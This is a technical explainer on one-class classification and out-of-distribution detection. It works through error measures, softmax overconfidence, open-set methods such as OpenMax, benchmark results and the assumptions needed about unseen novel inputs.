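# One-class classification for detecting novel inputs

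## What a one-class classifier is

One-class classification is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples of a single category, then decides whether each new input belongs to it. The examples are called normal data, where "normal" means only that they come from the known category. From them the model learns a region of possible inputs that should contain most normal cases, and it flags anything outside that region. *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021), a survey of methods for images, lists detecting abnormal events and spoofing in biometric checks among the applications. The need for such a method is perhaps easiest to see in machine monitoring.

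Sensors on wind turbines record temperatures, speeds and power output every ten minutes, and nearly all of the readings come from turbines that work. In *CARE to Compare*, Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) published 89 years' worth of such readings from 36 turbines on three farms, with 44 labelled periods that led up to a fault. They looked for as many faults as they could find and balanced them against 51 normal periods, so the data do not reflect the natural failure rate. Even so, faults are scarce on a single farm. The second farm has nine turbines, 257 recorded variables and six fault episodes. Each episode contains many ten-minute rows, but those rows all describe the same breakdown, so a two-class classifier for that farm would have to learn what failure looks like from six examples. Pooling the farms is of limited help because the other two record 86 and 957 variables and the sensors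 do not correspond.

The operator also can't simply collect more examples of faults. Tax (2001) points out in the doctoral thesis *One-class classification* that a full set would require destroying the machine in every possible way. When Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA (2012), studied fault detection in helicopter tail rotors, it had data on three failures, along with a historical database from one operator's fleet. A classifier trained on three failures may recognise a fourth of the same sort, but there is little reason to expect it to recognise a kind of failure that nobody has recorded.

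Labelled faults are still useful where they exist. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) compared supervised classifiers with a model of healthy behaviour on helicopter engine data, and the supervised classifiers performed strongly when trained on annotated failures. The one-class approach is for cases where such annotations are missing or cover only some of the possible faults.

### The task

Suppose normal inputs come from an unknown probability distribution P, and we have a sample x₁, …, xₙ from it. A one-class method uses the sample to build a novelty score s(x), which is higher the less an input x resembles the normal data. The user then picks a threshold t, and the detector flags x if s(x) > t and accepts it otherwise. The acceptance region is the set of inputs with s(x) ≤ t, and the learned boundary is the edge of that region.

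Tax sorts the methods for computing the score by what they estimate. Density methods model how densely the normal data fill each part of the input space and give a high score where the data are sparse. Reconstruction methods compress and rebuild each input, which should distort inputs unlike the training data. Boundary methods fit a surface around the normal data without estimating density, which is useful when the sample is small or does not reflect how often each normal condition occurs.

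*Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a simple reconstruction score for turbines. It uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the few combinations of variables along which the data vary most, and keeps enough combinations to account for 99% of the variation in a block of normal readings. To score a new reading, the method projects it onto those combinations, rebuilds all the original variables from the result, and takes the mean squared difference between the reading and its reconstruction. If two temperatures have always risen together and now one rises alone, the reconstruction is poor and the score goes up, even though neither temperature is unusual by itself.

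Someone has to decide what counts as normal before the classifier is trained. In the turbine data, Gück and colleagues count a turbine that idles while it waits to restart as normal, but not one that runs under a power restriction. Another operator could reasonably have chosen differently and would have obtained a different detector.

### Two errors, of which normal data reveal one

A detector can go wrong by flagging a normal input, which is a false alarm, or by accepting a novel one, which is a miss. Write Q for the distribution of novel inputs that the detector will actually meet. Then:

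- false alarm rate = the probability that s(X) > t when X comes from P
- detection rate = the probability that s(X) > t when X comes from Q

The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Raising the threshold can lower the false alarm rate and the detection rate, but never raise either. A detector that accepts every input has no false alarms but detects nothing. Gück and colleagues included this strategy and its opposite, rejecting every input, in their benchmark and designed their scoring so that both receive zero.

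The false alarm rate depends only on P, and the normal data are a sample from P, so one can estimate the rate by holding some normal inputs out of training and counting how many the finished detector flags. If it flags 20 of 2,000, the estimate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, provided the inputs are independent.

The detection rate depends on Q, and a pure one-class method has no sample from Q. More normal data would not fix this. Suppose a detector accepts some inputs and flags others. If all the novel inputs fall inside its acceptance region, its detection rate is 0; if they all fall outside, it is 1. Both cases are compatible with the same normal data, however much there is. According to Tax, the main complication of the subject is that one can estimate how many normal objects the classifier accepts and rejects, but not how many novel ones. Any claim about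 detection therefore rests on either an assumption about Q or a test set of novel inputs.

Liu and colleagues fitted their turbine model on one block of normal readings and set the threshold on a later block, at a level that about 0.5% of normal readings should exceed. They then tested it on 13 turbines that had played no part in choosing the method, using 19 normal stretches of data and 18 that led up to a fault. An alarm required roughly twelve hours of sustained flags. The detector caught 5 of the 18 faults and missed all five at the first farm. This detection rate could not have been predicted from the data used to set the threshold, because those data contained only normal readings.

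The false alarm rate was also higher than the theory suggests. On the normal stretches, the detector flagged an average of about 13.5% of readings instead of 0.5%. A false alarm rate estimated from normal calibration data is reliable only for future inputs that come from the same P, and turbine readings drift with time and operating conditions, as Liu and colleagues warn.

### AUROC and FPR@95

When a test set of novel inputs exists, researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with one or two numbers. To illustrate these numbers, suppose a detector gives whole-number scores from 1 to 6 to twenty normal inputs and twenty novel ones.

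| Novelty score | Normal inputs | Novel inputs | False alarm rate, flagging from this score up | Detection rate, flagging from this score up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 15% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5% | 75% |
| 6 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 45% |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the last two columns against each other. It is more useful to read it as the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. By that count, the novel input scores higher in 377.5 of the 400 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.94. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5, and one that ranked every novel input above every normal one would get 1.

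FPR@95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the novel inputs. Nineteen of the twenty novel inputs score 3 or more, and so do six of the twenty normal ones, so FPR@95 is 30%. The same detector's AUROC looks excellent because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would choose, whereas FPR@95 uses a single demanding one. Gück and colleagues make a similar complaint about AUROC for wind farms, where an operator has to run the detector at one threshold and cares about the faults and false alarms at that threshold.

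Both measures require novel inputs, so their values depend on the test set as well as the detector. Replacing the twenty novel inputs with subtler ones could lower the AUROC considerably, even with the same detector. FPR@95 also uses the novel inputs to set the threshold, which someone with only normal data could not do.

### A warning about "positive"

The names of the errors vary between papers. In medicine and much of engineering, a "positive" is the thing one is looking for, so a false positive is a false alarm. Gück and colleagues use the term this way. Many papers on one-class classification instead label the known class positive, because it is the one with examples. Perera and colleagues do this, as does Tax, for whom a false positive is an outlier that the classifier accepts. In the wind farm, "false positive" could therefore mean either a false alarm or a missed fault, which is arguably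 the worse error.

The swap also changes FPR@95, which becomes the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. In the table, that threshold flags scores of 5 and above, and FPR@95 is 25% instead of 30%. AUROC is the same under either convention if the score is reversed along with the labels. "Recall" can mean the share of novel inputs caught or the share of normal inputs accepted, depending on the convention. In this report, it always means the share of novel inputs caught, also called the detection rate, and a false alarm is always a flagged normal input.

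### Neighbouring tasks

Several neighbouring problems share methods with one-class classification, and authors do not always keep the names apart.

A one-class method starts from data that someone has already identified as normal. Outlier detection, in the strict sense used by Perera and colleagues, instead starts from an unlabeled mix of normal and abnormal data and tries to separate the two. Perera and colleagues class one-class methods as supervised learning because the training data is already known to be normal, while Sánchez and colleagues call their healthy-data model unsupervised. Both are describing much the same arrangement, so the choice of term matters little.

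Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for settings where the training data contain more than one class, typically because the goal is to protect an existing classifier from inputs it cannot handle.

An open-set recognition system must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs that belong to none of them. Perera and colleagues describe one-class classification as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with a single known class.

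"Novelty detection" is the least strictly defined of the terms. Perera and colleagues equate one-class novelty detection with one-class classification, since adding a threshold to a detector makes it a classifier. For Hayashi and colleagues, the familiar data in novelty detection can include several classes. "Anomaly detection" often covers all of these problems.

### Where the term came from

Hayashi and colleagues trace the idea to a 1975 paper by Minter, which called it "single-class classification", a term that did not catch on. The paper dealt with finding wheat in multispectral images for crop surveys. Minter's design needed labelled samples of wheat alone, whereas an ordinary classifier would also have needed labelled ground samples of every other crop in the image.

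Hush and Moya were evidently both using the term "one-class" by 1989, though the available records don't show which of them used it first. Hayashi and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found "one-class classifier" in a 1989 conference paper by Hush on training neural networks with one class. Sandia National Laboratories lists a paper by Moya from the same year, *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*, whose abstract describes performing "one-class classification" on image data. Tax credits a later paper with introducing the term, *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* (Moya and colleagues, 1993), and some reference works credit *Network constraints and multiobjective optimization for one-class classification* (Moya and Hush, 1996).

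The 1993 paper is still worth citing because it clearly explains why ordinary neural networks failed to recognise military-style targets in radar images while rejecting everything else. Many networks had open decision boundaries, so the region they assigned to a target extended without limit instead of closing around the examples. Moya's 1989 experiments had suggested the same problem. A first-order network, which uses weighted sums of the pixel values, could not generalise as a one-class classifier, while a second-order network, which also uses products of pixel values, did better. Products allow a boundary to curve back on itself, and the 1996 paper by Moya and Hush ensured that the boundary closed by constraining the network to form ellipsoids.

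Neural networks were slow to train on 1990s hardware, and around 2000 support vector methods, which enclose the normal data by solving an optimisation problem, became the standard approach. Neural networks did not become central to the field again until the late 2010s.

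## How a multi-class rule and a one-class boundary treat an unfamiliar input

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence if the picture has a feature that distinguishes the two animals. A one-class detector trained on the same cat and dog pictures might flag the airplane, but it could not tell a cat from a dog.

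### The multi-class rule

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes ends in K numbers, one score per class, known as logits. Write them f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

The classifier then picks the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest score. Suppose a picture scores 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the answer is "cat".

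A multi-class rule picks the class with the largest score, so it divides the whole input space among the known classes. Each boundary it learns separates one known class from another. According to Perera and colleagues, an open-set recogniser for C classes in effect needs C+1 boundaries, with the extra one separating the known classes from everything else.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so a picture that scored −6, −9 and −10 would get exactly the same probabilities as the one above. Low scores for every class may be a sign that a picture resembles none of them, but softmax discards that information.

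Bayes' rule gives the same result. If class k has prior probability π_k and produces inputs with density p(x | k), the correct probability of class k is π_k p(x | k) divided by the sum of that product over all known classes. Because the sum covers only known classes, this probability is conditional on the input belonging to one of them. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write the output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), where C is the set of known classes, and treat whether the input belongs to C as a separate question. A classifier can therefore give perfectly accurate probabilities for cats and dogs and still confidently label an airplane as one of them.

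### Two classes on a line

The effect is easy to see with a single measurement x and two equally common classes. Let class A be Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and let class B be Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the ratio of B's density to A's is

(x + 2)²/2 − (x − 2)²/2 = 4x,

which gives P(B | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). The multi-class rule answers B for every positive x and A for every negative one.

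For comparison, draw a boundary around each class that leaves out the 1% of its values furthest from its mean, which means those more than 2.576 away. The detector flags an input only if it lies outside both boundaries. A's region runs from −4.576 to 0.576 and B's from −0.576 to 4.576, so together they accept everything from −4.576 to 4.576. (Values that fall off the inner side of one region land in the other, so the detector flags only about 0.5% of normal inputs.)

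| x | P(B given x) | Distance to the nearer mean | Multi-class rule | One-class boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.97% | 0 | B | accept |
| 0 | 50% | 2 | tie | accept |
| 10 | almost exactly 100% | 8 | B | flag |

At x = 10, the rule assigns class A a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. But 10 is eight standard deviations above B's mean, and B produces a value that high less than once in 10¹⁵ draws. The rule correctly favors B, because 10 is twelve standard deviations from A's mean, but it only compares the two classes, and both are very poor explanations for the value.

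Both densities contain the factor exp(−(x² + 4)/2), which shrinks as x moves away from the two classes. This factor cancels in the ratio, leaving exp(2x) for B and exp(−2x) for A. A classifier with scores of 2x and −2x therefore gives the ideal probabilities without representing how rare the input is.

In this example, a confidence threshold cannot reject x = 10 without also rejecting every input between −10 and 10, because confidence increases with distance from zero in both directions. Refusing to answer whenever the larger probability is below 90%, for instance, rejects everything between about −0.55 and 0.55, roughly 7% of normal inputs, but still accepts x = 10.

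### Ambiguity and novelty

The input x = 0 is ambiguous because both classes produce such values, whereas x = 10 is novel in appearance because neither class does. Li and colleagues call the first label uncertainty and the second OOD uncertainty. Their main criticism of confidence-based detectors is that they use label uncertainty as a proxy for OOD uncertainty, so they flag familiar inputs that are hard to label and accept unfamiliar ones that are easy to label.

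An input can be both unfamiliar and ambiguous between the known classes. If the class means are moved to −5 and 5, x = 0 is five standard deviations from both, and the probability of B is still 50%. A confidence threshold would now correctly flag it. Rejecting low-confidence inputs works when novel inputs tend to fall between the known classes, but fails when they fall beyond those classes or overlap with one of them.

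The distinction also affects what to do after an input is flagged. A second measurement may resolve an ambiguous input, but not one from an unknown class. Someone has to work out what that input is and perhaps add a class for it.

### Confidence far from the training data

The scores in the example were straight lines. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that neural networks built from ReLU units behave the same way far enough out. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. This large family of networks includes standard convolutional and residual designs.

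The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the class scores have the form Vx + a for a fixed matrix V and vector a. As an input x is scaled by a growing factor α, αx therefore eventually enters one region and stays there. Every class score is then a linear function of α. Unless two classes have the same slope, one score exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, and it then holds for almost every direction.

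A reject option based on confidence will therefore not catch these inputs. However, having several classes does not cause this failure. The same paper also covers radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, every bump fades to zero and the scores become equal. Softmax then gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K, so a confidence threshold would correctly flag these inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes another remedy, an extra class whose score dominates those of the original classes as an input moves away from the training data.

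Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and no image can be arbitrarily far from the training set. A network's confidence on unfamiliar images therefore has to be measured experimentally.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, had already proposed a way to measure the problem. They call the region far from all known data "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there. For a recognition function f that equals 1 where it assigns the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, they define

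open-space risk = (volume of open space that f labels as the class) / (total volume that f labels as the class)

with both volumes measured inside a large ball that contains the training examples of the class. In the example with means at −2 and 2, let open space be everything beyond 4.576 in either direction, and let the ball run from −20 to 20. The multi-class rule assigns B to a stretch of length 20, of which 15.4 is open space, so its risk is 77%. If the ball runs from −100 to 100, the risk is 95%, and it approaches 100% as the ball grows. The boundary around B has a risk of zero, although only because the example used the same boundaries to say where open space begins. Scheirer and colleagues offer the formula as one possibility among several and do not fix what counts as far.

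Minimising open-space risk alone would be pointless, because a tiny region around one training point has almost none. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising the sum of open-space risk and a weighted error on the known data. The first term shrinks the labelled region, and the second keeps it large enough to cover the class. A weakness of open-space risk is that it measures volume, so an empty region that no input ever reaches counts as much as a region of the same size full of novel inputs.

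The 1-vs-set machine, proposed by Scheirer and colleagues, starts from a support vector machine that separates a class from others with a plane. The class gets everything on one side of the plane, a half-space. The method adds a second, parallel plane on the far side of the class and adjusts both, so the class occupies a slab. This greatly reduces the region assigned to the class, but in two or more dimensions a slab still extends forever along the planes. Training on a single class does not guarantee a closed region either. Scheirer and colleagues note that a one-class support vector machine with a linear boundary also accepts a half-space, the same defect Moya found in neural networks for radar targets.

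Closing the region makes the boundary harder to place. Tax and Duin (2001) explain in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* that a conventional boundary is constrained by examples on both sides, while a one-class boundary has examples on only one side, so it is hard to decide how tightly it should fit in each direction. A multi-class boundary between cats and dogs is therefore likely to be much better placed than either of two separate one-class boundaries.

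### Rejecting inputs by low confidence

Softmax confidence is still of some use for detecting novel inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the largest softmax probability from ordinary classifiers as the score and measured how well it separated familiar test inputs from unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar inputs | Novel inputs | Mean confidence on novel inputs | AUROC |
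|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Photos of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Letters in various typefaces | 92% | 0.85 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 0.75 |
| Words in newspaper text | Words in weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

The digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, even though noise contains no digit. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits usually received higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that softmax probabilities are misleading if read directly as confidence but often rank inputs well enough for detection. Detection was worst on the weblogs, which they describe as unusually similar to the training text.

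These results are consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks, which describes inputs at extreme distances. The test images had ordinary pixel values, and many evidently fell where the classifier was less sure than usual. Nothing in the training procedure guarantees this, so it may not hold for other networks or test sets.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, introduced in Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), tries to build rejection into the network's last step. It replaces softmax after training and works on the vector of class scores. A photo of a hammerhead shark should score high for "hammerhead", fairly high for other sharks and whales, and low for baseballs. If an artificial image is designed to score high for "hammerhead", its other scores probably won't fit this pattern.

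The method first averages the score vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class. It then measures how far those images lie from their class average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. For a new image, it considers the ten highest-scoring classes and uses the fitted distributions to estimate how likely the image is to be an outlier for each. It reduces each of those class scores accordingly and gives the amount removed to a new "unknown" class:

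- revised score of class j = v_j × w_j
- score of "unknown" = the sum over classes of v_j × (1 − w_j)

Here v_j is the original score, and the weight w_j falls as the image looks more like an outlier for class j. A softmax over the known classes and "unknown" gives the final probabilities. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold. In effect, it attaches a one-class model of each class to a multi-class network.

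Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on the image classifier AlexNet, using 50,000 images from the 1,000 known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images that other researchers had designed to look like nothing recognisable but still get confident answers. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, about 4.3% of the 80,000 images, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network.

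The experiment gives only limited evidence about unforeseen inputs, for two reasons. Half of the images to be rejected were fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting. OpenMax's settings are also chosen using a sample of images from unknown classes, which a pure one-class method would not have. OpenMax itself often misses an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as a new species of shark, because its scores almost match the known class's pattern. This is partly why Bendale and Boult keep the confidence threshold.

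### Better classifiers and maximum logits

By 2021 researchers had published many specialised methods for open-set recognition, most of which seemed to beat softmax confidence easily. Vaze and colleagues suspected that the baseline was weak because nobody had trained it well. On one standard test, a network learns 20 TinyImageNet classes and has to reject images from the other 180. The published AUROC of softmax confidence was 0.577. With longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty), it rose to 0.827. The two leading specialised methods had reached 0.793 and 0.782, and similar training raised the second to 0.825.

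They also replaced the largest probability with the largest logit. The largest logit keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax removes. Earlier work had found that networks tend to produce weaker features for unfamiliar images. In the example above, the picture that scored 4, 1 and 0 and the one that scored −6, −9 and −10 have the same softmax confidence, but their largest logits differ by 10. Across six benchmarks, the well-trained network with this score beat the best earlier methods by 0.7 percentage points on average.

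Standard training does not guarantee that the largest logit will be lower for novel inputs. Training depends only on softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to all of an input's scores leaves the objective unchanged. On the line with classes at −2 and 2, the scores 2x and −2x are ideal for classification, but the largest logit is 4 at the centre of B and 20 at x = 10. The detector would therefore rate the novel input as more familiar than a typical one. Logits help in practice because of a regularity in how networks happen to learn.

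The most cited finding of the paper by Vaze and colleagues is a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones. Part of this correlation probably arises because some datasets, such as handwritten digits, are easy in both respects. On ImageNet alone, with networks of many designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have better calibrated probabilities and so are less confident about novel inputs. But calibration describes predictions on inputs from the known classes, and by itself implies nothing about predictions on other inputs.

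In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 networks that shared an architecture and ImageNet training data but differed in training method, using 21 detectors and eight sets of novel images. Detection improved with accuracy only up to about 76%, the standard network's level, then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Methods that push accuracy higher, such as training on blends of two images, compressed the features and narrowed the spread of the largest logits, so known and novel images overlapped more. No detector was best for every network. A more accurate classifier is a reasonable first thing to try, but it still needs to be tested on novel inputs.

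### Where the benchmarks stand

The measured difficulty of detecting novel inputs depends mostly on how closely they resemble the known ones. Scheirer and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by its "openness", which depends on the numbers of classes in training and testing. Vaze and colleagues found that similarity matters more. On ImageNet, increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points, while choosing unknown classes more similar to the known ones lowered it by 5 or 6.

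In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) show the same pattern at a larger scale. They tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a classifier with 91.5% accuracy on the known classes. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of known images, a false alarm rate of 5%, and measured the share of novel images it missed. The best detector for each test set missed 1.2% of a set of plant photos and 16.9% of NINCO, whose makers had checked it by hand for images of known classes.

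It missed 65% of the paper's new test set, which contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation data that, on close inspection, show none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that had been labelled "electric ray". Human annotators had once accepted these images as members of known classes, and more than half show close relatives of their original class, so the set is about as hard as such a test can be. The best supervised classifier missed 64.4%. Even so, EVA02-L had an AUROC of 0.84 on this set.

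Models that match images with text detected novel images better when they were also given names of things outside the known classes. When a language model generated these names by listing close relatives of each known class, the best model missed about 51% of the novel images. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the same model the true names of the novel classes, it missed only 6%. Its image representation was good enough to separate novel images from known ones, but it needed the right names to do so.

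Results in applications vary just as widely. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) reports more than 99% accuracy in identifying known cattle by their muzzles and AUROCs above 0.99 for rejecting unfamiliar animals. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a model classified known seizure types from brain recordings with 55% to 74% accuracy. Softmax confidence detected unknown types with an AUROC of only 0.55, while a score that combines all the logits reached 0.64. These results are consistent with the link between accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

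Some published scores may be too high because the "novel" classes were not new to the model. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns against test splits that relabel a class as novel after the model has trained on it. Pretraining can cause a similar problem. In ImageNet tests by Vaze and colleagues, one network stood out from the trend, and it had seen the supposedly unseen categories during pretraining.

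### Designs for several known classes

A system that must both name known classes and reject unknown inputs can use a one-class method in at least three ways.

The simplest design puts one boundary around all the known classes together. It uses all the normal data at once, and the detector needs no class labels. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) describe a system that identifies insects in freshwater samples, where some specimens will belong to species missing from the training data. They train a single anomaly detector on all the known categories and send each flagged specimen to a scientist. The paper's main subject is how to guarantee a detection rate with the help of additional unlabelled data.

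A one-class boundary can accept unfamiliar inputs if it is too simple to follow the gaps between classes. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to both of the Gaussians with means at −5 and 5 has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. A boundary that excludes 1% of this fitted distribution accepts everything from −13.1 to 13.1. That includes x = 0, which is five standard deviations from the mean of either class, and x = 10, which is just as far beyond the mean of B. A more flexible method could find the two clusters, but it would have to infer from the data the grouping that labels give directly.

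The second design draws one boundary per class and flags any input that falls outside all of them. In the same example, it accepts only values within 2.576 of −5 or 5, so it flags both x = 0 and x = 10. However, each boundary is learned from fewer examples, which is a serious problem for rare classes. Misses also add up across regions. If each of 100 regions accepts a different 0.1% of the novel inputs, the system misses 10% of them. Where regions overlap, the system needs another rule to choose a label.

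Training ordinary classifiers on each class against all the others is an inadequate way to get per-class boundaries. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) explains that the "others" in training are only the known classes, so the classifier acquires a biased picture of what lies outside the class.

The same paper describes the third design, in which a one-class detector first rejects unfamiliar inputs and a multi-class classifier then labels the rest. Each part does the task it is suited to, and an engineer can replace one without retraining the other, but their errors combine. If the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs and the classifier labels 90% of those correctly, the system handles 85.5% of normal inputs correctly. Reporting detection and accuracy separately hides this combined error, so some benchmarks, including *A Baseline Study and Benchmark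 for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), also report a measure that counts a known input as correct only when the system both accepts it and labels it correctly.

The third design can also treat ambiguity and novelty separately. With means at −2 and 2, the detector would flag values beyond 4.576 as novel, and the classifier could mark values within 0.55 of zero as ambiguous. This design is probably the best starting point for most systems that already have a working classifier. A separate boundary for each class is more attractive when the classes are well separated and each has plenty of data.

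### What class labels add and what they discard

All three designs depend on the features used to draw the boundary, and class labels affect those features in two opposing ways. Perera and colleagues say that good features for one-class classification should be compact, placing inputs of the same class close together, and descriptive, placing inputs of different classes apart. Multi-class training encourages both properties. A network that has learned to separate many kinds of bird has had to represent bill shapes and feather colours, which may also distinguish a species it has never seen. A network trained on only one class has no labelled differences to learn from.

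A network trained on labels may not keep information that does not help separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs as novel inputs. Telling a cat from a truck does not require the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A detector that measured distance from the known classes in those features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. It drew boundaries around the known classes, as a one-class method would, rather than using softmax confidence, but it failed because the features no longer separated cats from dogs.

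Li and colleagues tested how much information larger networks lose by training a simple linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet-trained networks, using labelled examples of both known and novel images. The classifier still could not cleanly separate the harder novel sets from the known images. Where the features did retain the information needed, irrelevant features often obscured it. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved one distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average, but choosing them required examples of the novel images, and directions chosen for one novel set made detection worse on others.

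## What must be assumed about inputs never seen

Suppose an engineer has already fixed the features and knows the distribution P of normal inputs exactly. The boundary is still undetermined, because many regions hold the same share of P. If a measurement follows a standard Gaussian, for instance, each of these detectors has a false alarm rate of 1%:

| The detector flags | It suits novel inputs that are |
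|---|---|
| values more than 2.576 from zero | extreme in either direction |
| values above 2.326 | unusually high |
| values within 0.0125 of zero | stuck at the average |

Something like the last detector, perverse as it looks, would be needed to catch a broken sensor that keeps reporting its average value. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) draw several regions that each hold 95% of the probability mass of the same Gaussian and note that infinitely many such regions exist.

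The choice would be easy if Q, the distribution of novel inputs, were also known. If P and Q have densities p and q, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector with the highest detection rate for a given false alarm rate flags the inputs where q(x)/p(x) is largest. Normal data provide information only about p, so every one-class method has to assume some q, explicitly or implicitly.

Most methods flag inputs where p, the density of normal inputs, is low. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that this rule is best if q, the density of novel inputs, is constant wherever normal inputs occur, and that most work in the field implicitly assumes a constant q. If novel inputs cluster where normal ones are common, the rule can do arbitrarily badly.

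### Level sets and the reference distribution

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) made the assumption explicit in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They start from the common idea that anomalies are not concentrated, and they measure concentration relative to a reference distribution μ, which the designer chooses in advance to represent novel inputs. The density of P relative to μ, h(x), is how many times more common inputs like x are among normal inputs than among reference inputs. The detector accepts x if h(x) exceeds a level ρ, so its acceptance region is a level set of h. Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates don't specify μ, but Steinwart and colleagues observe that such methods implicitly assume a uniform μ.

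The choice of reference can completely change which inputs the detector flags. Suppose normal inputs x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so high values are more common than low ones, and the detector flags 1% of normal inputs.

| Density of the reference distribution | h(x) | Inputs flagged | Share of reference inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 2x | x below 0.1 | 10% |
| 3x² | 2/(3x) | x above 0.995 | 1.5% |

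With a uniform reference, the detector flags the low end. If novel inputs favour high values even more strongly than normal ones do, it should flag the high end instead. That would catch only 1.5% of these novel inputs, but flagging the low end would catch just 0.1%.

Steinwart and colleagues also showed that finding a level set is a two-class problem. Draw an input from P with probability s = 1/(1 + ρ) and from μ otherwise. By Bayes' rule,

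probability that x came from P = s·h(x) / [s·h(x) + 1 − s],

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ. An ordinary classifier that learns to tell normal samples from reference samples in these proportions is therefore learning the level set. The level ρ acts as the odds that an input is novel. In the uniform example, ρ is 0.2, which means five normal inputs for every reference input, and the two explanations are equally probable at x = 0.1.

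This equivalence lets a designer compare detectors without any real novelties. The level set is unknown, so the designer cannot directly measure how far an acceptance region departs from it, but can measure the fraction of held-out normal inputs the detector flags and the fraction of reference inputs it accepts. The detector's error is the sum of these two fractions, weighted by 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ/(1 + ρ) respectively. As this error approaches its minimum, the acceptance region approaches the level set.

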